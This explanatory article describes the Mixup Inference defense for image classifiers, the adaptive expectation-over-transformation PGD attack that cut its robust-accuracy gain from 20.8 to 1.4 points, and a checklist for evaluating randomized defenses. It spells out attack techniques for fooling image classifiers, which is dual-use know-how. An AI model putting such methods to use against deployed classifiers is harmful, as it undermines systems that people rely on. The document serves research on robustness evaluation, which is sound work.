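# Mixup Inference: an adversarial defense and the adaptive attack that broke it

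## What Mixup Inference does to an image and why it was expected to help

Mixup Inference is a defense for image classifiers, programs that assign a label such as "cat" or "truck" to a picture. It is meant to protect them against pictures altered to produce a wrong label. The method comes from *Mixup Inference* by Pang, Xu and Zhu, a 2020 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. It leaves the trained classifier, called the base model, unchanged. The defense blends each incoming picture with randomly chosen clean images, runs the base model on the blends and averages the results.

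### Attacks, attackers and training methods

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced such images by searching for the small change that most increased a network's error. The changes were barely visible, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data.

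An attacker with no limits could simply swap in another picture, so researchers fix a perturbation budget, ε, the largest change the attacker may make. In the tests of Mixup Inference the budget applies to each pixel separately and equals 8/255 of the pixel range, about 3%. The standard way to spend it is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put forward as the strongest attack that relies on gradients alone. The attacker repeats one update:

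x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇_x L(x_t, y)) )

L is the classifier's loss, which is high when the true label y gets a low score. The gradient ∇_x L gives the direction to change each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small step α in that direction, and the projection Π limits each pixel's total change from its original value to at most ε.

Mądry and colleagues also used this attack to train networks, a method called adversarial training. For each training image, the attack searches for a perturbation that gives a high loss, and the optimizer then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The resulting networks resist attack better but make more mistakes on ordinary images.

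Mixup training had a broader purpose. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, wanted networks that memorize less and behave more simply between their training examples. They trained on weighted averages of two images, with the labels averaged in the same proportion:

x̃ = λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j,  ỹ = λy_i + (1 − λ)y_j

A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog is therefore labeled "0.7 cat, 0.3 dog". During training, λ varies at random between 0 and 1. As a by-product, mixup training made networks somewhat more robust to attack. Under a one-step attack on ImageNet, a benchmark with a thousand classes, the mixup network misclassified 75.2% of images and an ordinary network 90.7%. With ten steps the figures were 99.6% and 99.9%, so the advantage almost disappeared. *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2021) later explained the robustness to one-step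 attacks by showing that lowering the mixup loss approximately lowers an upper bound on the loss under attack.

*Interpolated Adversarial Training* (Lamb, Verma and colleagues, 2019) combined mixup with adversarial training. Each update averages the mixup loss on a clean batch with the mixup loss on a batch of adversarial examples that keep their original labels. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, adversarial training alone raised the error on unaltered images from 4.43% to 12.32%. The combination reduced it to 6.45%.

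Attackers also differ in what they know. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguished oblivious attacks, which target the bare classifier without knowledge of any defense, from white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the defense and its parameters. White-box access allows an adaptive attack, which Athalye and colleagues (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define as one constructed after the defense is complete and with knowledge of it. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, regard resistance to oblivious attacks as a bare minimum, because a defender cannot count on keeping an algorithm secret. They let a defender keep fresh random choices secret, provided the attacker knows how the defense makes them. An attacker on Mixup Inference would therefore know the mixing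 ratio and the pool of clean images, but not which images will be drawn.

### The algorithm and its variants

A mixup-trained network still classifies an attacked image directly, which Pang and colleagues called a passive defense. They wanted to use the effect of mixup training at test time too. Shimada, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) had already blended test images in *Data Interpolating Prediction*, which built the mixing into the classifier so that training and test images were treated the same way. Their aim was to improve ordinary accuracy, not to defend against attacks.

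Mixup Inference handles an input x in four steps.

1. Run the base model on x and record the label it predicts, ŷ.
2. Draw a label y_s, then draw a clean image x_s that has this label.
3. Form the blend x̃ = λx + (1 − λ)x_s and run the base model on it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, N times in all, and average the N vectors of class probabilities. The label with the highest average is the answer.

λ is fixed during inference, unlike in training. Pang and colleagues used 0.5 for base models with mixup training and 0.6 for those with interpolated adversarial training. They set N to 30, so one classification takes about thirty times the usual computation. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes the defense slightly differently, with 15 or 5 draws depending on the variant. It also describes an average of logits, the raw scores that a network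 converts into probabilities, whereas the derivation below needs the probabilities themselves.

The variants differ in how they choose the label in step 2. As an example, an attacker perturbs a photograph of a cat until the base model labels it "truck".

MI-PL (for "predicted label") always draws images of the predicted class, so it blends the perturbed cat with real trucks. This makes more sense as a way to detect attacks than to recover the right label, since every blend contains real evidence for the wrong label. A real truck blended with other trucks should keep its full truck score, whereas the perturbed cat should lose some of its truck score. A marked drop in the predicted label's score is therefore a sign of attack.

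MI-OL ("other labels") draws evenly from all the classes except the predicted one. It blends the cat with birds, ships, frogs and sometimes other cats, but never with a truck. The clean images therefore add no support for the wrong label, which makes this the variant for correct classification. The drawback is for unattacked inputs, because MI-OL also blends a real truck with everything except trucks.

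MI-Combined is meant to avoid that drawback. It checks each input with MI-PL and applies MI-OL only to inputs the check flags. In Pang and colleagues' released code, MI-Combined uses λ = 0.5 for the check, λ = 0.4 for MI-OL and a detection threshold of 0.2.

### A linear part and a nonlinear part

The case for expecting any of this to work rests on a simple model of the classifier. Suppose mixup training has succeeded completely. On clean images and their blends, the network then computes a function H that satisfies

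H(λx_i + (1 − λ)x_j) = λH(x_i) + (1 − λ)H(x_j)

and gives every clean image a score of 1 on its true label and 0 elsewhere. An adversarial input is a clean image x_0 plus a perturbation δ. It lies away from the clean images and their blends, so Pang and colleagues add a second, nonlinear term for it:

F(x_0 + δ) = H(x_0) + G(δ; x_0)

G is the change that the perturbation makes to the predicted class probabilities, and it depends on both δ and the clean image. Since the probabilities always sum to 1, the entries of G sum to 0. A successful attack makes G negative on the true label and positive on the wrong one. If the attack changes the base model's prediction from "cat" to "truck", both with full confidence, G is −1 for cat and +1 for truck.

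Blending changes both terms. The blend of x_0 + δ with x_s equals x̃_0 + λδ, where x̃_0 = λx_0 + (1 − λ)x_s is the blend of the two clean images. The network's output is therefore

F(x̃) = λH(x_0) + (1 − λ)H(x_s) + G(λδ; x̃_0)

A clean input has no G term, and MI-PL leaves its scores unchanged because the two blended images share a label and λ + (1 − λ) = 1. MI-OL keeps the prediction correct but lowers its confidence. With ten classes and λ = 0.6, the true label scores 0.6 in every blend. The remaining 0.4 goes to whichever label the defense drew, so over many draws it spreads evenly across the other nine labels, at 0.4/9, or about 0.044, each.

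For MI-OL to classify clean images correctly in this ideal model, the true label's average score, λ, must exceed the average score of each other label, (1 − λ)/(L − 1), where L is the number of classes. Multiplying out gives λL − λ > 1 − λ, and hence λ > 1/L, so λ must be above 0.1 for ten classes. At λ = 0.3, a single blend gives 0.7 to the randomly drawn label, and the true label scores highest only after averaging over many blends. When λ is above one half, the true label scores highest in every blend.

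For adversarial inputs the same arithmetic, again with ten classes and λ = 0.6, gives the following average scores.

| Input and method | True label (cat) | Label the base model predicts (truck) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, base model alone | 1 + G_cat(δ; x_0) | G_truck(δ; x_0) |
| Adversarial, MI-PL | 0.6 + G_cat(λδ; x̃_0) | 0.4 + G_truck(λδ; x̃_0) |
| Adversarial, MI-OL | 0.644 + G_cat(λδ; x̃_0) | G_truck(λδ; x̃_0) |

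The extra 0.044 in the last row comes from the one draw in nine that is another cat. If blending removed the perturbation's effect entirely, cat would beat truck by 0.6 to 0.4 under MI-PL and by 0.644 to 0 under MI-OL. Because of this larger gap, MI-OL can tolerate much more of the perturbation's remaining effect, which is why Pang and colleagues preferred it for classification.

### Perturbation shrinkage and input transfer

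Everything now depends on how far G falls when the defense blends the image. Pang and colleagues split the fall into two parts:

G(δ; x_0) − G(λδ; x̃_0) = [G(δ; x_0) − G(δ; x̃_0)] + [G(δ; x̃_0) − G(λδ; x̃_0)]

The first bracket is input transfer. The attacker computed δ to push one image over a decision boundary, but the perturbation now sits on a different image that changes with every draw. Older randomized defenses added noise or rotated the picture slightly, which kept the input close to the original. Blending in 40% of an unrelated photograph moves it much further. If a perturbation works only near the image it was made for, a change that large should remove most of its effect. Pang and colleagues also expected the randomness to make white-box attacks harder.

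The second bracket represents perturbation shrinkage. Blending multiplies δ by λ, so when λ = 0.6, the maximum change per pixel falls from 8/255 to 4.8/255. Smaller perturbations generally do less harm.

The second mechanism also weakens the original image by the same factor, so the cat is present at only 60% strength. Suppose that the perturbation's effect shrinks exactly in proportion, from 1 to 0.6, and that input transfer contributes nothing. Under MI-PL, truck then scores 0.4 + 0.6 = 1 and cat scores 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, just as before the defense. Under MI-OL, truck's score falls to 0.6, but it still wins because cat scores only 0.044. If all the probability that cat loses goes to truck, the residual effect has to drop below about 0.32, half of 0.644, for MI-OL to restore the right answer, and below 0.1 for MI-PL. At λ = 0.5, the value in the released code's example command for MI-PL, the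 two labels would tie even if the perturbation had no remaining effect.

This is more demanding than the criterion Pang and colleagues use. They count the defense as an improvement when the true label's average score rises and the wrong label's falls. MI-OL meets that criterion in the proportional case, even though the final answer is still "truck".

So the defense needs the damage to fall faster than the perturbation shrinks, or to depend heavily on the particular image underneath. That fits the Mixup Inference paper's premise that adversarial examples come mainly from nonlinear behavior close to each input. It fits less well with an older explanation. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that the primary cause is the linear nature of neural networks. If networks were strictly linear, a perturbation at 60% strength would have 60%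 of its effect on any image, and neither mechanism would help enough. Real networks need not follow either account exactly. The step from raw scores to probabilities is itself nonlinear, so a modest fall in a raw score can produce a large fall in probability, or hardly any.

Neither mechanism guarantees a minimum level of performance against an attacker who knows about the defense. Shrinkage caps the size of the perturbation that reaches the network. But input transfer relies on the attacker having computed δ for the unblended image, and the equations don't limit G for a perturbation designed to work on blends. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked the defense with perturbations of this kind.

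### How linear a mixup-trained network is

The model also wrongly predicts that MI-PL and MI-OL detect attacks equally well. Detection depends on how much further the predicted label's score falls for an attacked input than for a clean one. Suppose again that blending removes the perturbation's effect entirely. Under MI-PL, an attacked input's truck score falls from 1 to 0.4 and a clean input's score stays at 1, a difference of 0.6. Under MI-OL, the attacked score falls from 1 to 0 and the clean score from 1 to 0.6, also a difference of 0.6. The model gives the two variants equal differences for any remaining effect and any λ. In practice, Pang and colleagues found MI-PL the better detector. They attributed this to a gap between the ideal linearity of H and what mixup training achieves.

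They assumed that a network with unlimited capacity and enough clean data would reach H. The evidence that real networks approach H is rather loose. Zhang and colleagues tested predictions at points between pairs of training images and counted a miss whenever the answer was neither of the two labels. Mixup training reduced the misses. But a network that answers "cat" with full confidence on a 60/40 blend of cat and dog passes this test, although H requires a cat score of exactly 0.6. *Beyond Dark Knowledge* (Medina, Honeine and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the network's output on a blend and the weighted average of its outputs on the two originals. This divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, so a perfectly linear network scores zero.

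In *When does mixup promote local linearity in learned representations?*, Chaudhry, Jayasumana and colleagues (2022) applied a similar comparison to each layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier throughout training. Mixup made the first and last layers more linear than ordinary training did, but made several of the middle layers less linear. They concluded that the network as a whole stays nonlinear from input to output. Their main experiments used small sets of labeled images, as few as 250, so the size of the effect may not carry over to the base models that Pang and colleagues used. Still, the result is a poor sign for Mixup Inference, which needs the network's output on a blend of images to be a weighted average of its outputs on those images.

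More capacity would not necessarily close the gap. *Preventing Manifold Intrusion with Locality* (2022) proves that, in one dimension, the function with the lowest mixup loss is only piecewise linear, because different pairs of training points can produce the same blend. If a cat is at position 0, a dog at 1 and another cat at 2, the midpoint of the two cats is the dog's position. A function that is linear between the cats would have to output "cat" there, but the training label is "dog". No function can satisfy both requirements, however flexible it is. Photographs have thousands of dimensions, so exact collisions should be rare, but the example shows that H can be impossible for some datasets.

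The other half of the assumption, that clean images get full scores, also has exceptions. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) includes a constructed dataset on which mixup training fails to minimize the error on the original examples. It also shows that mixup training does minimize that error under mild conditions on the data, so for natural images this half looks like the safer one.

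Pang and colleagues suggested training with mixup for more epochs (passes through the data) to bring the network closer to H. But too many epochs may make the network perform worse on new data, according to a later paper, *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (2023).

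## The original tests and the attack that removed the gain

Pang and colleagues tested the defense mainly on CIFAR-10, with ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, as the base model. They attacked each of 1,000 test images with 200 steps of PGD at ε = 8/255. The attack was untargeted, so any wrong label counted as a success, and oblivious, meaning it was aimed at the base model alone.

| Training of the base model | Test-time defense | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (oblivious attack) |
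|---|---|---|---|
| Mixup | None | 93.8% | 3.1% |
| Mixup | MI-OL | 83.9% | 18.3% |
| Interpolated adversarial | None | 89.7% | 42.5% |
| Interpolated adversarial | MI-OL | 84.2% | 63.3% |

With mixup training alone, MI-OL raised robust accuracy by 15.2 points and lowered clean accuracy by 9.9 points. With interpolated adversarial training, it raised robust accuracy by 20.8 points and lowered clean accuracy by 5.5. An ideally linear network would have lost no clean accuracy, so the loss gives a rough idea of how far the real networks were from the ideal.

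Pang and colleagues also compared MI-OL with four older ways of randomizing an input: Gaussian noise, random rotation, the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues (2018), and the random cropping and rescaling of Guo and colleagues (2018). MI-OL beat all four on the base model with interpolated adversarial training. But *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* had already reported adaptive attacks that reduced the methods of Xie and Guo to 0% accuracy on ImageNet. An oblivious comparison only ranks the methods by how much each one disrupts a perturbation made without taking that method into account.

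Pang and colleagues also tested MI-OL on two base models trained without mixup, one with ordinary training and one with plain adversarial training. Both did worse than their mixup-trained counterparts. The team took this as evidence that the defense exploits the linearity that mixup training encourages, and does more than add randomness. This reading is reasonable, but the base models also differ in other ways, and these attacks were oblivious too.

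### The first adaptive attack

Tramèr and colleagues chose Mixup Inference as a case study partly because randomized defenses are hard to evaluate. Most attacks are designed for models that always give the same output for the same input, and they often fail on models that don't. This can make a randomized defense look stronger than it is.

Most of the original evaluation's main text dealt with oblivious attackers, who don't know about the defense. The researchers who later broke Mixup Inference considered such attackers too easy to defend against to be interesting. A short section covered adaptive attacks, but its attack left MI-OL with roughly 57% accuracy on the model with interpolated adversarial training, compared with about 63% under the oblivious attack. Knowing the defense should almost always help an attacker much more than that, so the small difference made the researchers suspect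 that the attack was badly suited to the defense.

The *Mixup Inference* paper also describes its attack inconsistently. The main text describes running PGD several times on the same image and averaging the resulting adversarial examples, while the appendix describes a single PGD run that averages gradients over several blends at each step. Tramèr and colleagues read the source code and found that it averaged the finished examples, as the main text describes. They regarded this as the weaker method, since averaging several ineffective adversarial examples is unlikely to produce an effective one.

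An example with a single pixel and invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose the defense blends the image with one of three clean images, each equally likely, and raising the pixel by 1/255 changes the loss as follows:

| Clean image in the blend | Change in loss when the pixel rises by 1/255 | Perturbation that PGD finds for this blend |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.2 | +8/255 |
| B | +0.2 | +8/255 |
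| C | −1.0 | −8/255 |

Averaging the finished perturbations gives (8 + 8 − 8)/3, or about +2.7 (in units of 1/255), which is only a third of the budget and in the wrong direction. The average change in loss per unit is (0.2 + 0.2 − 1.0)/3 = −0.2, so raising the pixel by 2.7 units lowers the average loss by about 0.53. An attacker who averages the gradients first gets −0.2, lowers the pixel by the full 8 units and raises the average loss by 1.6.

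The finished perturbations record which way each pixel should move but not how much that move matters. Blend C matters five times as much as A or B, but that information is lost before the attacker takes the average. The example even gives the original attack too much credit, because it assumes that each PGD run uses one of the blends. Tramèr and colleagues describe the individual runs as non-adaptive, meaning that the runs did not account for the blending at all.

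More runs would not fix this. With more samples, the average of the finished perturbations becomes more stable, but in the example above it settles on the wrong direction. The example command in the *Mixup Inference* code tries between 1 and 30 samples, with ten PGD steps.

### Averaging gradients at every step

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), a way to estimate the gradient of a randomized defense by averaging gradients over several random draws. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* explains it for a classifier f that first applies a random transformation t to its input. The attacker wants to change the expected output, and the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient:

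∇_x E_t[ f(t(x)) ] = E_t[ ∇_x f(t(x)) ]

The attacker can't compute the right-hand side exactly, since that would require every possible draw, so they estimate it from a sample of draws at each step.

For Mixup Inference, the transformation is the blend. If s_1 to s_N are the randomly drawn clean images, the defended classifier computes

F̄(x) = (1/N) Σ_k F(λx + (1 − λ)s_k)

and the attacker follows the gradient of L(F̄(x), y). Blending and averaging are both differentiable, so ordinary backpropagation works through the whole defense. Each blend contains x at weight λ, which multiplies the gradient by λ as well. This makes no difference to PGD, which uses only the sign of the gradient. Blending makes the perturbation smaller when it reaches the network, but it doesn't hide the direction in which the attacker should move.

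The number of draws per step matters because a noisy gradient slows the search. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) treats such attacks as stochastic optimization. For ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a suitable step size, the error after T steps is on the order of 1/T + σ/√T, where σ measures the noise in the gradient estimate. Averaging N independent draws divides σ by √N, so 15 draws reduce the noise to about a quarter of its single-draw level.

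Attackers using PGD have another reason to average the gradients, and must do so before taking the sign, because the sign discards each gradient's size. In the one-pixel example, an attacker who uses a single draw per step moves the pixel the right way only a third of the time, so over many steps the pixel drifts the wrong way. With 15 draws per step, the averaged gradient has the right sign about 92% of the time.

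Tramèr and colleagues built their attack on the code that Pang and colleagues released. They attacked MI-OL on the base model with interpolated adversarial training, the strongest in the original paper, and used the same perturbation budget of 8/255.

1. Draw a fresh set of clean images, as many as the defense uses when it classifies.
2. Blend the current perturbed image with each of them, run the base model on the blends and average the outputs.
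3. Compute the loss and backpropagate through the averaging, the base model and the blending to the pixels.
4. Move each pixel by 1/255 in the direction that raises the loss, and stay within the budget.

They repeated this step 50 times. A pixel needs only 16 steps of this size to cross its permitted range, from 8/255 below its original value to 8/255 above, so later steps could correct earlier mistakes. They drew fresh images for each step because a perturbation fitted to 15 fixed images might fail on the next 15. For the same reason, they drew new images when they tested the finished perturbations.

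### What remained of the benefit

The attack reduced MI-OL's robust accuracy to 43.9%, compared with 42.5% for the base model without the defense. The gain fell from 20.8 points to 1.4.

Even the 1.4 points are doubtful. If the test used 1,000 images, as the original one did, the standard error of a 43.9% accuracy is

√(0.439 × 0.561 / 1000) ≈ 0.016

or about 1.6 points. For the difference between two such figures from separate samples it would be about 2.2 points, and somewhat less if both came from the same images. The gain under the oblivious attack was more than nine times that error. The gain that remains is smaller than the error.

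The true accuracy is probably even lower. Tramèr and colleagues thought that more steps or repeated attempts would reduce it further, but stopped because the blending made each run computationally intensive. At 15 draws per step, 50 steps require 750 forward and backward passes per image, compared with 200 for a PGD-200 attack on the base model. The base model's 42.5% accuracy was also measured against only one attack, so a stronger attack might lower it too.

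This gain is small and uncertain, and the defense lowers clean accuracy by 5.5 points, which means about 55 more errors than the base model makes on 1,000 unaltered photographs. It also needs many times the usual computation. Someone who expects only oblivious attackers might still accept these drawbacks, because the 63.3% was measured against such attackers. But expecting only oblivious attackers would be risky for a published defense with public code.

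MI-OL loses less accuracy under attack than the base model does. The attack removes 40.3 points from MI-OL's clean accuracy of 84.2%, while PGD-200 removes 47.2 points from the base model's 89.7%. So an image that the defended classifier gets right when clean is slightly more likely to stay right under attack. This doesn't help a user much, because the difference is partly due to the defense misclassifying more images before any attack begins.

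### Why shrinkage gains almost nothing

The calculation below uses the linear model from the previous section to examine why so little of the benefit survived, even though blending weakens the perturbation. Neither paper gives this calculation. It uses MI-OL with λ = 0.6 and ten classes, and the same example of a cat that an attacker wants the classifier to label "truck".

Let g be the total amount by which the perturbation moves truck's score relative to cat's on the base model:

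g = G_truck − G_cat

On the clean photograph, the base model scores "cat" 1 point above "truck". Let g be the amount by which the perturbation shifts this gap toward "truck". The base model switches to "truck" when g exceeds 1 and is completely confident in the wrong answer when g = 2. Assume that the perturbation's effect shrinks in exact proportion to its size and is the same on every blend. Blending scales the perturbation to 0.6 of its original size, so it then shifts the gap by 0.6g.

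Cat's lead shrinks too, by an amount that depends on what the base model predicts.

- If the base model still predicts "cat", cat scores 0.6 and truck 0.044, so the lead is 0.556. The attack succeeds when 0.6g > 0.556, or g > 0.926.
- If the base model predicts "truck", cat scores 0.644 and truck 0, so the lead is 0.644. The attack succeeds when 0.6g > 0.644, or g > 1.074.

| Effect on the base model (g) | Base model's answer | MI-OL's answer |
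|---|---|---|
| Below 0.926 | Cat | Cat |
| 0.926 to 1 | Cat | Truck |
| 1 to 1.074 | Truck | Cat |
| Above 1.074 | Truck | Truck |

MI-OL corrects the base model's errors in one narrow band, makes its correct answers wrong in another band of the same width, and changes nothing elsewhere. Shrinking the perturbation to 60% of its strength barely helps when the evidence for the right answer also shrinks to between 56% and 64%.

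An attacker who knows the defense can do slightly better than the table suggests. Suppose the strongest perturbation available for an image has g = 1.05, which fools the base model but not MI-OL. The attacker can weaken it to g = 0.95. The base model then predicts "cat" again, MI-OL starts sampling trucks as well, and the defended classifier predicts "truck". An image is therefore vulnerable if its strongest perturbation exceeds 0.926, compared with 1 for the base model alone. Under these assumptions, shrinkage by itself makes the classifier slightly easier to attack.

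Input transfer, the idea that a perturbation made for one image loses its effect on a blend, therefore explains nearly all of the gain in the oblivious test. An adaptive attacker can remove this gain by using EOT to choose the δ that maximizes the average effect on the blends themselves, so the perturbation no longer has to transfer from a single image to a blend.

The calculation doesn't prove that such a perturbation exists, because it assumes that G is linear and acts equally on all blends. A real network could respond so differently to each blend that no single perturbation would work well on most of them. The 43.9% result is the evidence that the attacker can usually find one that does for this base model. The slight disadvantage that the linear model gives MI-OL doesn't predict the exact accuracy, because real networks aren't linear and the bands are so narrow that small departures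 from linearity can matter more than the bands.

### Differences between the two papers and untested variants

The two papers report different mixing ratios. Tramèr and colleagues say that λ was 0.6 in all experiments, whereas Pang and colleagues also list 0.5 and 0.8 for some settings. The released code uses 0.6 for the model under attack, so this difference shouldn't affect the main result. The papers also use different numbers of draws, which could matter a little because averaging fewer blends makes both the defense's outputs and the attacker's gradients noisier.

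The papers also differ on whether the defense averages probabilities or logits, which can change its answer. Suppose truck's logit leads cat's by 6 in one blend and trails it by 2 in two others, with the remaining classes negligible. The average logit lead is (6 − 2 − 2)/3, about 0.67 in truck's favor. But truck's probabilities are 0.998, 0.119 and 0.119, which average 0.41, so cat wins. A single blend with an extreme logit can outweigh several others, while averaging probabilities limits each blend's influence because no probability can exceed 1. The attack ran on the released implementation and backpropagated through it, so its result doesn't depend on which description is correct.

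Tramèr and colleagues tested only MI-OL, as Pang and colleagues had privately suggested. They did not attack MI-PL, MI-Combined or Mixup Inference used as a detector. They also left out models trained with mixup alone, and they did not test on CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with 100 classes that Pang and colleagues had also used.

The linear model gives little reason for optimism about these. Shrinkage alone never changes MI-PL's answer. If the base model is right, cat's lead stays at 1, and a perturbation with g below 1 can't overcome it. If the base model is wrong, the lead falls to 0.2, far less than the perturbation's remaining effect. MI-PL also wouldn't detect a fully confident attack, because truck's score would stay at 1. On CIFAR-100, MI-OL would correct the base model in an even narrower band, with g between 1 and about 1.007 at λ = 0.6.

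An adaptive attack could do the most damage to models trained with mixup alone. They keep only 3.1% accuracy without the defense, so if the attack removed the gain as thoroughly as it did on the stronger model, they would have almost no accuracy left. The effect on MI-Combined is harder to judge, because a threshold decides whether MI-OL runs at all. The threshold could make the gradient harder to follow, but it also lets the attacker succeed either by evading the check or by fooling MI-OL after being flagged.

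## How to test a defense that makes random choices

The first adaptive attack on Mixup Inference was too weak. This kind of error is hard to notice because a weak attack and a strong defense both produce high robust accuracy. The seven steps below help tell the two apart. They draw on later work about randomized defenses and on the checklist by Carlini and colleagues, who warn against following any such list mechanically, since an ineffective defense could pass every item.

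### 1. State the attacker's knowledge and budget

No experiment can refute a claim of robustness unless the claim states its conditions. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities. For a randomized defense, the tester should also say whether the attacker can compute gradients or only see outputs, and whether the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

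*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a random factor to defend against attackers who can only send images and read the scores. These attackers have to average repeated queries to estimate the true scores, and a wider range of factors means they need more queries. This protection is useful where making many queries is difficult. But a positive factor never changes which label scores highest, so an attacker who has the model's weights can leave the scaling out.

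The attack's budget, meaning how much it may change the image, matters just as much. Diffusion purification is a defense that adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator called a diffusion model. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack called DiffBreak reduced two standard versions of this defense to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. DiffBreak makes smooth changes guided by how similar the images look, without the usual cap on how much each pixel can change. The result should worry anyone who relies on these defenses, but it doesn't refute a claim of robustness to changes of up to 8/255 per pixel.

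A claim that covers only a list of named attacks is a bad sign, because a real attacker can use others.

### 2. Measure the base model under a strong attack

The benefit of a defense is its improvement over the base model, so the tester needs a reliable measurement of the base model's accuracy under attack. Attacking the base model first also tests the attack code without randomness. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier should lose nearly all its accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255. A larger budget should never raise accuracy, and doubling the number of attack steps should barely change it. If doubling the steps does lower accuracy noticeably, the attack needs more steps.

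The base model should include any special training that comes with the defense. ME-Net, a defense that Tramèr and colleagues also attacked, randomly deletes pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. When they attacked its classifier without this stage, they could not get accuracy below 10%. Training on reconstructed images had apparently made the classifier itself slightly robust. Without this measurement, a tester would have attributed that robustness to the random deletion at test time.

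### 3. Fix the randomness and attack again

The tester picks one set of random draws and uses it both to build the attack and to score it. For MI-OL, this means fixing the clean images for every label the base model might predict, because the pool they are drawn from depends on the prediction. The defended classifier then always gives the same answer for the same image. If the attack still fails, randomness can't be the reason, and Carlini and colleagues think the attack is probably faulty. Once the attack succeeds, they suggest restoring the randomness gradually and checking that the success rate starts to fall.

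Tramèr and colleagues used this check on a classifier built from generative models. Their adversarial examples for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each worked about 90% of the time. When they fixed the random seed, the success rate rose to 100%, so the earlier failures came from the classifier's randomness and not from a weakness in the attack.

The results for diffusion purification are less clear. In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) fixed the noise in DiffPure, one such defense. Its robust accuracy was 67%, compared with 88% with fresh noise, and they concluded that most of its robustness comes from the denoising. In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that similar purifiers lost most of their robustness when the attacker knew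 every random draw.

The second result looks more reliable. Lucas and colleagues treated the initial noise as DiffPure's only random component, but Liu and colleagues found that a purifier that also adds noise during denoising stays fairly robust until the attacker knows the random draws from both steps. The 88% is also suspiciously close to the 89.3% clean accuracy that Liu and colleagues measured for DiffPure, which suggests that the attack on the randomized version hardly worked. A tester should therefore find every source of randomness in the code and hold it constant.

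### 4. Attack the full defense with one simple loss

The attack should cover everything that happens to the image, including any blending and averaging. For a classifier like MI-OL, the ordinary classification loss on the averaged output is enough. Tramèr and colleagues recommend a loss for which a higher value always means a stronger attack. They also advise against adding terms without a clear need, because a complicated attack is hard to debug when it fails.

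Testing a defense that detects attacks requires a different loss. One detector that Tramèr and colleagues studied compares the classifier's scores before and after adding noise to the image. Its designers had attacked it using PGD and EOT, with little success. PGD had produced wrong answers with unusually high confidence, which the detector could recognize. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image so that its scores matched those of an ordinary image from another class. This fooled the classifier every time, and the detector caught 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none. MI-PL also detects attacks by comparing scores before and after a random change, so testing it would probably require a similar loss.

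When a defense contains a stage that is hard to differentiate, a common shortcut is to run the stage normally but compute gradients as if it left the image unchanged. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that most work on purification defenses considered this the strongest white-box attack, because full gradients required too much memory. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), the shortcut works poorly on diffusion purifiers because they noticeably change even clean images, whereas simple filters and JPEG compression mostly preserve them. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradients with a technique that saves memory by repeating some calculations, and considered the heavy computation worthwhile to avoid a false sense of security.

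If random guessing or another method without gradients finds adversarial examples that PGD misses, the gradients are probably misleading. Failing to find any is weaker evidence that the gradients are reliable, because the defense's randomness also disrupts most methods that don't use gradients.

### 5. Tune the attack until accuracy stops falling

The tester has to choose the step size, number of steps and number of random samples per step. Tramèr and colleagues advise averaging over samples to stabilize the gradient. Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, questioned whether this is always necessary. They attacked a defense that rotates each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees in either direction. With 50 gradients per image, PGD succeeded on 100% of images, whether it took 50 steps with one sample each or ten steps with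 five samples each.

They then repeated earlier attacks on five defenses with one sample per step, often with smaller steps.

| Defense | Gradients and success with averaging | Gradients and success without averaging |
|---|---|---|
| Random cropping and rescaling | 30,000; 100% | 1,000; 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000; 100% | 200; 100% |
| Random removal of neuron activations | 5,000; 100% | 500; 100% |
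| Keeping only the largest activations | 100,000; 100% | 40,000; 98.4% |
| Detection by added noise | 4,000; 100% | 4,000; 96.1% |

Small steps hardly change the image, so many of them in a row average over the random draws anyway. But when two attacks both reach 100%, comparing them can't show which would do better against a stronger defense.

Averaging becomes useful when the defense is more random. Gao and colleagues also attacked a classifier that adds heavy Gaussian noise to its inputs, this time aiming for a particular wrong label. With 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it took 100 steps and averaged ten gradients at each, and on 34.8% when it took 1,000 steps with one gradient each. Tramèr and colleagues found a larger effect on ME-Net, where a 200-step attack left 35% accuracy and averaging 40 gradients at each step reduced this to 15%. Averaging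 used far more computation, but ME-Net's original evaluation had already tried repeated restarts, which don't make up for noisy gradients within each run.

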